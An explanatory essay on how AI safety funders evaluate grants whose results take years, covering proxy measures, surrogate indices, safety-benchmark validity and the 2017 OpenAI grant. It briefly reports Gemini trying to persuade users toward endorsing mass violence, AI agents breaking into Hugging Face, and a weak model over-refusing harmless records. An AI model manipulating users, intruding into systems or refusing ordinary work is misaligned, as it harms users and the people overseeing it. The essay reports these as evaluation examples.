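# Judging whether AI safety grants are working when results take years

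## What AI safety funders pay for and why results come late

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially catastrophes such as someone building a biological weapon with an AI system's help, or a system acting on its own that people can no longer correct. The field includes technical research on how AI models behave and how to control them, and governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that constrain the companies building the models. AI companies and governments pay for some of this work. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the rest, including independent research groups, fellowships that train newcomers, and think tanks that draft policy.

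AI safety funders pay to prevent harms that might be many years away, and in the meantime they have to decide which grantees to fund again. By contrast, a funder who buys bed nets can count the nets and then look at malaria deaths.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which range from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare. Its giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, in more than 200 grants.

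In that March 2026 letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically during the year because some teams would spend their time starting new organisations. By May, the AI teams expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money in 2026, plus more from dozens of other donors they advise. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the total for all causes was on track to reach $2 billion.

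The other funders are smaller. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors and directed over $60 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with help from temporary evaluators. Manifund makes many small grants and gives budgets to regrantors, who make grants on their own judgement. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, entered the field in 2026.

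Much more money may follow. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Smith reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent a tenth of that each year, that would be $37 billion a year, though only some of it would go to AI safety.

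Very few people choose the grants. In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker roughly estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Even if they had only the $1 billion from Good Ventures to place, each would have to direct between $17 million and $33 million a year. That leaves little time to check what earlier grants did.

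### How a grant is made

The familiar route to a grant starts when an applicant proposes a project and a budget. A grantmaker investigates and can also reshape the plan, for example by asking for a larger version of one part or by making the second half of the money conditional on milestones. If the grantmaker is convinced, they write a recommendation for whoever has the final say, and the funder pays. The grantee later sends a report, and at some point the funder has to decide on a renewal, a further grant to the same grantee.

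Grantmakers also look for a gap in the field, sketch an organisation that could fill it and headhunt a founder. Coefficient Giving finds that this takes far more work per dollar at the start but achieves more later if the new organisation grows. It also makes early judgement harder. A new organisation has no track record, so the first grant rests mostly on what the grantmaker thinks of the founder and the idea.

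The grantee's report is often the weakest part of either route. Funders do not want to overload small organisations with paperwork, and many ask for nothing specific, so grantees choose what to include. One grantee listed making 20 policy recommendations as a success. When the donor's adviser pressed, the grantee said that only a fifth of them had led to any change, even a partial one. Everything in the original report was true, but it left out this result, which the donor needed to know.

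### From activity to final outcome

Each of those steps has a name, and a real grant helps to tell them apart. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give, made five grants on AI risk in the first half of 2026. The largest was $500,000 to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Of that, $400,000 came from a Founders Pledge fund and $100,000 from donors in the charity's community. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), FAR.AI is developing tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The tests are for a consortium that serves the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act.

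An activity is the work the grantee does, here designing test conversations and running models through them. An output is something that work produces, such as a finished set of tests or a paper on the results. An outcome is a change in the world that follows from the output. If the AI Office adopted the tests and made a company fix a model that failed them, that would be an outcome. The final outcome is the grant's purpose, a lower chance of catastrophe from AI.

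FAR.AI had produced an outcome before this grant. Its earlier test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, showed that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. According to Founders Pledge, after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is about as clear an outcome as AI safety grants produce. Founders Pledge considered it when deciding to make the grant, but the $500,000 paid for later work, so the outcome doesn't count as a result of the grant.

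Monitoring means tracking a grant as it runs, for example by checking whether FAR.AI hired the people, finished the tests and delivered them on time. Evaluation is a broader assessment of what the work achieved, including its outcomes and their causes. It costs much more than monitoring, which mostly uses facts the grantee already has on file, and it often produces only an estimate. A funder who only monitors can still catch a stalled project, but may pay for years for well-run work that changes nothing.

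### Four questions about one grant

A donor who asks whether a grant is working may be asking any of four questions. Was the decision sound given what the grantmaker knew at the time? Has the grantee performed? Did the money make a difference? Is the funder's whole portfolio working? The answers can differ for the same grant, and people often treat evidence about one question as an answer to the others.

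Berger likes to cite a $250,000 grant that Coefficient Giving made in 2019 to a side project of students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The students wanted to run a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, admits 4 to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

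Those figures mainly show that the programme performed well. It ran, it attracted good applicants, and its alumni found relevant jobs. They are much weaker evidence that the 2019 decision was sound. Berger concedes in Coefficient Giving's letter that many of its most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all", and a success that nobody predicted cannot show good foresight. To judge the decision, someone would have to ask whether, given what the grantmaker knew in 2019, a small chance of a large success was worth $250,000.

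This approach is called hits-based giving: a funder accepts that most grants will fail because it expects a few large successes to make up for them. Berger gave Smith a similar reason for the organisation's decision to take up AI risk a decade ago, when the subject seemed strange to most people. He called it "a low probability, but a really big outcome". One failed grant therefore doesn't count for much against the person who recommended it. But people can offer the same defence for every failure, including the careless ones, and because successes are rare, a funder needs to make many grants before a run of failures is much evidence of a problem.

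Whether the money made a difference is a separate question. Without it, MATS might have found another donor in 2019, or it might have folded. Smith asked Berger whether organisations such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Coefficient Giving helped to start, would exist without philanthropic funding, and Berger said they clearly would not. He may well be right, but the question was about philanthropy as a whole, so his answer doesn't show what would have happened if Coefficient Giving alone had said no.

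A portfolio is also hard to judge as a whole. More than tripling the technical safety budget in a year shows how much a funder spends, but not whether the portfolio is working. Two hundred well-run projects could still share one mistaken idea of where the danger lies, or leave the most important gap unfilled. A portfolio could also be very successful even if most of its projects failed. Coefficient Giving deliberately funds a range of approaches and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. That is sensible under so much uncertainty, but it also leaves the funder without a single plan to check the portfolio's progress against.

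### Delay, invisible success and the missing comparison

The most obvious obstacle to judging whether these grants work is delay. A fellowship takes months, and its graduates then need jobs and time to do useful research. An AI company has to adopt the resulting method, which then has to matter in a dangerous situation that may arise years later, or never. Coefficient Giving began to fund AI safety in 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT, and the first MATS grant took about six years to look as good as it does now. A funder cannot make a grantee wait six years for an answer. By the time the results are clear, the staff, the organisation and the technology have all changed, so a lesson about 2019 may be a poor guide to a decision in 2026.

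Waiting would not be enough to judge these grants, because nobody can observe a disaster that was avoided. The Nunn-Lugar programme is a useful precedent from outside AI. Under it, the United States removed weapons from the former Soviet Union after the Cold War and helped secure the nuclear material that remained. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) took the programme as an inspiration in its essay *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. The essay quoted Joe Biden, a senator when the programme passed, who called it "the most cost-effective national security expenditure in American history".

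Officials could count the weapons they removed, but not the thefts they prevented. Praise for the programme therefore rests on the argument that loose nuclear material is dangerous and the programme left less of it unsecured. That argument is strong because people understood well how a stolen warhead could kill. Experts still disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe, so the argument that AI safety work reduces the danger is weaker.

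Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence that safety grants had worked. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, and that a set of grants, if it works, lowers this to 0.9%, which would be a very valuable result. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then 90.4% (0.99^10) if the grants don't work and 91.4% (0.991^10) if they do. A funder who started at 50% confidence that the grants worked should move to only about 50.3% after ten years without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe did happen in that time, the funder should drop only to about 47.5%, since one was possible whether or not the grants worked.

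The remaining obstacle is that nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews about AI risk, asked participants to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to say what it had done to prevent it. This is a good way to draw out people's theories, but it relies on a comparison they can only imagine.

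This problem affects visible outcomes too. Google changed Gemini after FAR.AI's disclosure, and the timing suggests that the disclosure mattered. But Founders Pledge points out that Google is the only major AI company whose published safety framework tracks manipulation as a formal capability. Given that interest, Google might soon have built its own tests. FAR.AI may have caused the change, or brought it forward by two years or by two months, and the value of its work differs greatly between those cases.

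### What faster AI progress has changed

Some of the delays have shortened since 2025. Early that year, Coefficient Giving found that better AI models had made experimental safety research easier, so the main shortage had shifted from useful research directions to money and talent. Researchers can now look for a worrying behaviour in a model that millions of people use, report it, and see whether the company fixes it.

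Official deadlines have the same effect. Founders Pledge gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force on manipulation tests, which aimed to deliver measures to the EU's AI Office before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A funder could find out that same summer whether the measures had arrived in time.

Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The following July, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI called in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. This was only eight months after the grant, but that somewhat understates how long the funding took to produce results, because Coefficient Giving had backed Redwood from its early days and OpenAI was drawing on expertise that had taken years to build.

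OpenAI's call is good evidence that Redwood knows things a leading AI company needs to know in a crisis. It is much harder to establish whether Redwood's analysis made the next breach less likely. Berger told Smith that recent progress in AI made the early bets look "quite prescient". That seems fair about the choice of cause, because the organisation's staff expected this sort of trouble long before most people did. But the danger arriving as predicted is no evidence that the grants have reduced it, and a pessimist could even cite the breach as a sign that a decade of funding had failed. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants, so neither success nor failure can be ruled out.

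Coefficient Giving has begun to plan more seriously for the possibility that very powerful AI arrives soon. If it does, a careful five-year study of this year's grants might come too late to improve the decisions made in the meantime.

### What large donors say they can tell

In a survey by Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. All 22 were earning to give, meaning they take well-paid work in order to donate much of the income. Six worked at leading AI companies, including four of the 13 who could not tell.

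Twenty-two people are too few to support a percentage for donors in general, and the split among the six does not show that insiders know less than anyone else. The results do suggest that being close to the technology does not solve the problem. Future Matters, which ran the survey, has supported over 90 clients in AI governance, biosecurity and climate protection, according to On Think Tanks' *future matters*. In 2026 it received $301,600 from Founders Pledge to coordinate about 130 organisations, many of them in AI policy. It has a stake in how donors see this field, although a finding that most of them cannot see results does little to promote it.

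The 13 donors said they could not tell whether governance work succeeds, and there may be two reasons for this. The first is that they lack ordinary information, which they could get by asking a group which bill it worked on, what wording it wanted, and whether that wording stayed in the text. The second is that those answers would not show whether the law makes a catastrophe less likely, or whether it might do harm.

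Even ordinary information can be hard to get because, as Future Matters itself pointed out, a policy group that publicly takes credit for a government's decision can damage its relations with the officials who made it. Some of the best evidence of influence therefore reaches donors only in private conversation, where others cannot check it.

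## Proxy measures: papers, job placements and policy adoption

Funders cannot see whether a grant made a catastrophe less likely, so they look instead at the papers a research group publishes, the jobs its trainees take and the wording it gets into a law. Proxy measures like these stand in for an outcome we can't observe yet. Medical researchers use them too. A cancer trial might take many years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often measure whether their tumours shrink.

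A proxy can mislead even when everyone measures it honestly. American and European regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 and 2000 because trials showed it lowered blood sugar. It later became a standard example of a drug that improves a proxy but can harm patients in another way. Failures like this are one reason statisticians have tried to define exactly when a proxy is valid.

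### When a proxy is valid

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the usual condition in 1989. In the notation of Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, it is:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

W is whether someone received the treatment, S is the short-term measure (the "surrogate"), Y is the long-term outcome, and X is what we know about the person from before the treatment. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The formula means that once you know a person's short-term result and background, knowing whether they had the treatment doesn't help you predict their long-term outcome.

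This condition is much stricter than a correlation between the proxy, S, and the outcome, Y. It fails if the treatment affects the outcome other than through the proxy. Smaller school classes, for instance, may raise adult earnings by improving social skills that a maths test misses. The condition also fails if something unmeasured affects both the proxy and the outcome. Ambition might help a fellow both get a job at a safety organisation and do good research there. A funder who noticed that people in these jobs do good research would then overestimate the benefit of getting less ambitious people into them.

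In the worst case, a treatment raises the proxy but lowers the outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that increases users' short-term engagement but leaves fewer of them using the product later.

One proxy rarely captures every route, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index. They need two sets of data: an experiment that records who had the treatment and their short-term results, and older records of other people that include both short-term results and long-term outcomes. From the older records they estimate the index:

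μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average long-term outcome among people with short-term results s and background x. If chance decided who got the treatment, the estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the two groups in the experiment:

τ = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 4. In older records, each extra point in maths is associated with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance. The index then predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 5 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 percentage points, years before anyone graduates.

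The method also requires comparability, meaning that the link between short-term results and long-term outcomes is the same in the experiment as in the older records. Athey and colleagues illustrate this with online adverts. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked often bought the product. A clickbait advert gets many clicks from people with no interest in buying, so a sales forecast based on those earlier clicks would be far too high. Forecasts of a grant's long-term results can be too high for a similar reason when grantees learn which number a funder watches.

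Even an established proxy can fail in a new setting. Progression-free survival, the time before a cancer gets worse, predicts fairly well how long patients with advanced colorectal cancer will live. But according to IFP, a think tank, it is a poor predictor in breast cancer, where regulators used it to approve the drug bevacizumab. They reversed the decision when later studies found no effect on survival.

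### How well the surrogate index predicts long-run results

Testing these assumptions requires data that include the treatment, the proxy and the final outcome together. Athey and colleagues had such data for a job-training programme in four parts of California, where researchers had followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to predict them from short-term results there and records from the other three sites. Six quarters of data produced an estimate close to the measured nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct nine-year estimate. Athey and colleagues suggest building a "library" of such cases, so that future evaluators can look up which short-term measures have worked for similar programmes.

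Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a harder test using nine randomised trials from development economics. The trials covered treatments such as cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy, and measured outcomes 5 to 20 years later. For each trial, the researchers hid the long-term outcomes, predicted them with a surrogate index, and compared the prediction with the actual outcomes.

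The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the index underestimated it by about 0.05, or around half. This is probably partly because the short-term surveys missed some of the ways the treatments worked. The prediction models also pulled everyone's forecast towards the average, which shrank the gap between treated and untreated people. But the index removed a lot of random noise, and its standard errors were on average 52% as large as those from the real long-term data.

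Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound. That is fair if the unmeasured pathways affect the outcome in the same direction as the measured ones, as they plausibly do for deworming, which might raise incomes through both schooling and social skills. That assumption is less reliable for AI safety grants. A technique that makes models easier to control could also help a company build more powerful models sooner, in which case the estimate would overstate the benefit.

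A better fit between the index and the long-term outcome in the older records did not detectably reduce the bias, so a strong correlation should give a funder little reassurance. The typical error also seemed larger for complicated programmes, which most fellowships and policy campaigns resemble, than for simple ones (0.107 against 0.059 standard deviations), although 16 treatments were too few to be confident of the difference.

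### No past catastrophes to learn from

Technology companies can check proxy measures much more easily than AI safety grantmakers can. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested the surrogate index against 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, running more and shorter tests was worth the loss in reliability. Netflix can see which customers stay, and it can repeat the comparison whenever it likes.

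There are no past cases of AI catastrophe, so better record-keeping would not make it possible to estimate μ. An estimate would require records of many situations in which safety researchers published more or less, or trainees took more or fewer safety jobs, and of whether a catastrophe followed. Even a real catastrophe would provide only one case, with many possible causes.

Funders therefore use a cruder method, often without noticing. They take the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate". In industry, companies can at least check the factor later. A funder who counts job placements is using a conversion factor from placements to safety, but usually hasn't written it down and has no data to estimate it from.

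A funder can check a proxy against an intermediate outcome. For example, it could find out whether companies use the most cited papers, whether fellows still do safety research three years after their first job, or whether a clause in a law changed how a company tests its models.

A proxy may not predict lower risk even if each step between them is fairly well correlated with the next. Suppose that citations had a correlation of 0.6 with use by AI companies, and that use by AI companies had a correlation of 0.6 with lower risk. The correlation between citations and lower risk could then be anything from −0.28 to 1 (0.36 plus or minus 0.64). If the two correlations are equal, each has to exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that the overall correlation is positive. In practice nobody can measure the correlation between use by AI companies and lower risk, so the case for it rests entirely on argument.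 That is a good reason to prefer proxies that leave fewer steps to argue about, such as a change in how a deployed model behaves.

### Research: citations, benchmarks and use by companies

Citations are easy to count and show that other researchers noticed a paper, but some may come from papers that disagree with it. Citation counts also rise as a field grows. If twice as many papers come out each year and their reference lists stay the same length, a typical older paper can collect twice as many citations without being any better. And work that helps make models more capable has a larger audience than work that only makes them safer, so citation counts may be higher for research with the smallest benefit for safety.

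Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test questions or tasks, look like a more direct measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measured safety. The paper, by a team led from the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of results from 12 knowledge and reasoning tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings matched using Spearman's correlation, where 100% means the same order and 0% means no relationship.

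Two benchmarks of "alignment" with human preferences correlated strongly with capability, MT-Bench at 78.7% and Chatbot Arena at 62.1%. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Both alignment benchmarks also correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training, so a company could raise its "alignment" score simply by training a bigger model.

A more capable model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes is safer, whatever caused the improvement. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable, and a safety grant is supposed to pay for something they would not otherwise do. A test that measured nothing would have a low correlation with capability, so a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues also caution.

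The models in that study are now old, and later work suggests more mixed results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on BBQ-accuracy, a well-known test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. A funder who judged it by uptake would call it a great success, although it may mostly measure reasoning.

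*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models, because the headline score gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record.

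Another of the four, AgentHarm, gives models higher safety scores for completing less of a harmful task. The top scorer among 18 models was Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model that wrongly labelled 96% of harmless records as unsafe on R-Judge. It may have scored well on AgentHarm partly because it could not finish the tasks. So greater capability can raise or lower a safety score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help with weapon design.

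A grantee's chart of a few models can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared across 18 (+0.02).

Use by an AI company or a government is better evidence than a citation because it takes time and money. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 people who developed a common format for recording test results. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has adopted the format, which shows that it meets a need. But comparable records make AI safer only if the tests measure the right dangers and somebody acts on bad results. Founders Pledge itself warns that testing requirements without good tests only make AI appear safe.

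The same worry applies to Google's response to FAR.AI, described earlier. Gemini improved on the topics that FAR.AI had tested, but a funder would also want to know whether it improved on others. If Gemini also complied less with requests for manipulation on those topics, Google probably fixed the general problem and not just the examples.

### Training: job placements

Talent programmes usually report how many of their alumni work in AI safety. This is a sensible measure, since a fellowship whose alumni all left the field would have failed at its main task. But showing that the programme caused the placements requires a comparison group.

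Even placements that a programme caused may add little. If an organisation has one vacancy and 50 good applicants, a fellowship that helps its alumnus win the job has mainly changed who does the work. The benefit is how much better that person does the job than the runner-up would have. Placement rates can also rise because more jobs are labelled "AI safety", or because a programme admits people who were about to get such jobs anyway.

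The value of a government placement depends on whether the person can affect decisions. One organisation proudly reported that an official it had placed had written a memo about an AI safety decision for the National Security Council, which advises the US president. About a week earlier, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite of what it recommended.

The memo shows that the placed official had reached a position of responsibility, and most good advice to governments fails at least once. But the organisation presented access as influence. A common indicator, whether someone is still in the institution after 24 months, has the same weakness, because an official could stay for years and never change a decision. Asking for a few decisions that the official worked on, including ones that went the wrong way, would be more useful.

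### Policy: recommendations, citations and text in bills

The grantee mentioned earlier was counting an output when it listed 20 policy recommendations as a success. Any group can raise that number by splitting one recommendation into three. Four of the 20 were implemented at least in part, which is much more informative but still doesn't show how well the grantee did. That could be an excellent result if one of the four closed a serious gap, and a group could reach 100% by recommending only what officials already planned to do. The donor also needs to know which four were implemented and what changed as a result.

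Policy groups can report many other signs of progress, some much closer to a change in the world than others.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can rise while safety does not |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with legislators or officials | The group has access | Officials listen politely and do nothing |
| Citations in consultation responses or committee reports | Officials know the work | They cite it to reject it, or to show that they consulted widely |
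| Wording in a draft bill | Drafters found the text useful | The bill dies, or amendments empty the clause |
| A clause in an enacted law | The wording survived negotiation | Nobody enforces it, or companies already complied |
| A company changes its practice | The law affected behaviour | The new practice addresses the wrong danger |

The strongest policy groups can trace language in an enacted law to something they published, and a donor can verify this by comparing the documents. The comparison doesn't show whether the clause is good, and people who take AI risk equally seriously often disagree about that.

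A donor can at least stop a group from choosing its indicators after the results are in by agreeing on a handful in writing before paying the grant. Otherwise, the group could list ten possible successes and later report only the two that happened. Some donors also ask for a probability on each target. One adviser to donors estimates that the work takes a grantee about half a day a year, but someone who has worked at a grantee says it usually takes longer, especially when several funders each negotiate their own list. A shared set of indicators would reduce that work, but it would also give every grantee the same few numbers to aim at.

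### The Center for AI Safety's model of field-building

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models of field-building programmes, which bring more people into AI safety research. It wrote down the conversion factors, which most funders avoid doing, and measured every programme in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models resist inputs designed to fool them.

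For each participant, the model calculates:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral adds up research over the 60 years after the programme starts. The benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

The simplest example is an imaginary $200,000 course for ten undergraduates. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would work for 58 years. The course would lead them to choose a relevant topic instead of an irrelevant one. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total, which is 58 per million dollars.

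The full model adds many more judgements. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of a scientist. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed. For a programme of undergraduate stipends, the adjustments for delay, productivity and people leaving AI cut the estimate from 18,000 QARYs per million dollars to 340.

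| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (secondary school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
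| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The assumptions explain some of the stranger numbers. The scientist produces 84 QARYs in one year because the model uses ten times average ability and a topic ten times as relevant, with a small reduction for delay.

In the model, the social event is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) puts the event's cost at roughly $15 per participant, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes, which implies about 350 participants. The estimated benefit is therefore about 0.43 QARYs per participant, or five months of an average scientist's work. This result depends on a very small assumed shift in what participants went on to study, multiplied over long careers and by the tenfold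 weight for professors.

Readers soon asked where the assumed shifts came from. The modellers replied that they had asked people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and afterwards, and had combined the answers with the Center's view of which topics matter. They had not discussed the Atlas figures with Atlas's main organisers, who were too busy. One critic said that the approach might be fine for turning intuitions into decisions, but told outsiders little beyond what the intuitions were.

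The modellers' best defence was that these guesses barely affect the ranking, because the assumed shift in research topics differed only about twofold between most of the professional programmes, while the cost per participant differed about twentyfold. The critic answered that the twofold difference was itself one of the guesses. This criticism seems right, and the modellers' own sensitivity test supports it. The test showed that two plausible views about which research topics matter could change a programme's estimated benefit more than a thousandfold.

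The Center also had a stake in the results, since it ran several of the programmes. That doesn't seem to have determined the ranking, because its own summer course came second from last.

The model is more useful for showing why people disagree. At the default discount, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who thinks research will become 20% more valuable each year, because researchers will have better AI models to study, would give up a year of research today for 0.23 years then. These two people will disagree about whether to fund students or established researchers, and data on placements won't settle their disagreement.

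QARYs also exclude work by politicians, lobbyists and officials, so a donor can't use them to compare a fellowship with a policy group. The model estimates research produced, not how much that research lowers the chance of catastrophe, which would have required much stronger assumptions. Using this nearer outcome makes parts of the model checkable. The modellers recommended that future assessments compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

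## When a result can count as success or as harm

Counting papers, placements or clauses in laws helps a funder only if more of them is better, and for some AI safety grants nobody can be sure of that. A method that makes an AI model behave better also makes it easier to sell, and money that buys a say in a company's safety work also helps the company grow. Two people can therefore agree about everything such a grant led to and still disagree about whether it did good.

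### Size and direction

A funder can be unsure how large a grant's effect is or whether that effect is good or bad. Monitoring mostly helps the funder estimate the size of the effect.

Suppose a grant pays for a new way to train AI models, and every company that adopts it changes the risk of catastrophe by the same amount. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that this change is a reduction, which scores +1 per company, and a 40% chance that it is an increase, which scores −1. With n companies, the expected effect is:

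n × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2n

If monitoring shows that ten companies adopted the method instead of one, the expected effect rises from 0.2 to 2. But the chance that the grant did harm is still 40%, and any harm is now ten times as large. Learning before paying whether the method reduces or increases risk would be worth much more, because the funder would then pay only if it reduced risk. The expected effect with ten companies would then be 10 × 0.6 = 6.

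Wide adoption can be a bad sign, because companies quickly adopt whatever helps them sell products. Suppose they widely adopt 90% of the methods that raise risk but only 45% of those that reduce it. A funder who thought a method had a 40% chance of raising risk should increase that estimate to 57% (0.36 / 0.63) after seeing it widely adopted.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit just over a year old. The grant came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who with one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

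Open Philanthropy valued its seat on OpenAI's board more than what the money would do. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", though it also expected the money to do some good by itself. It thought the few organisations at the front of AI research would be essential to safety, because they could employ safety researchers and make the subject respectable. It also thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, encourage research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and press for analysis of future policy problems.

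Open Philanthropy also listed questions for its later reviews: whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, and whether the two organisations agreed about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a positive force or Open Philanthropy was helping it become one. The list included no signs of harm. Under one of the questions, OpenAI's progress towards very powerful AI would have counted in the grant's favour, although someone worried about a race between companies would see that progress as harmful.

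The prediction that OpenAI would matter was right. When Elon Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of the four remaining directors. The organisation created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Several senior staff then left and founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was one of the founders, and he gave up his board seat, citing a potential conflict of interest. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later the board, which by then included the former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Pressure from staff and Microsoft brought him back within days, and Toner lost her seat.

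OpenAI restructured its for-profit company in 2025, after state attorneys general demanded changes to the plan. The nonprofit still has formal powers over the company, but the two boards have almost the same members, as 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* points out. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

The grant drew criticism before these events. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must instead be getting the endorsement of a leading safety funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

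The sum was probably not trivial to OpenAI, though. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of around $32 million. A grant of $10 million a year would have covered almost a third of that.

But the grant sped OpenAI up only if OpenAI could not have found the money elsewhere. Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of the funder's money, thinks that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner. He wrote that its first donors might also have given more. He puts the chance that OpenAI would never have started at "effectively 0%", and hopes the grant even slowed AI progress a little.

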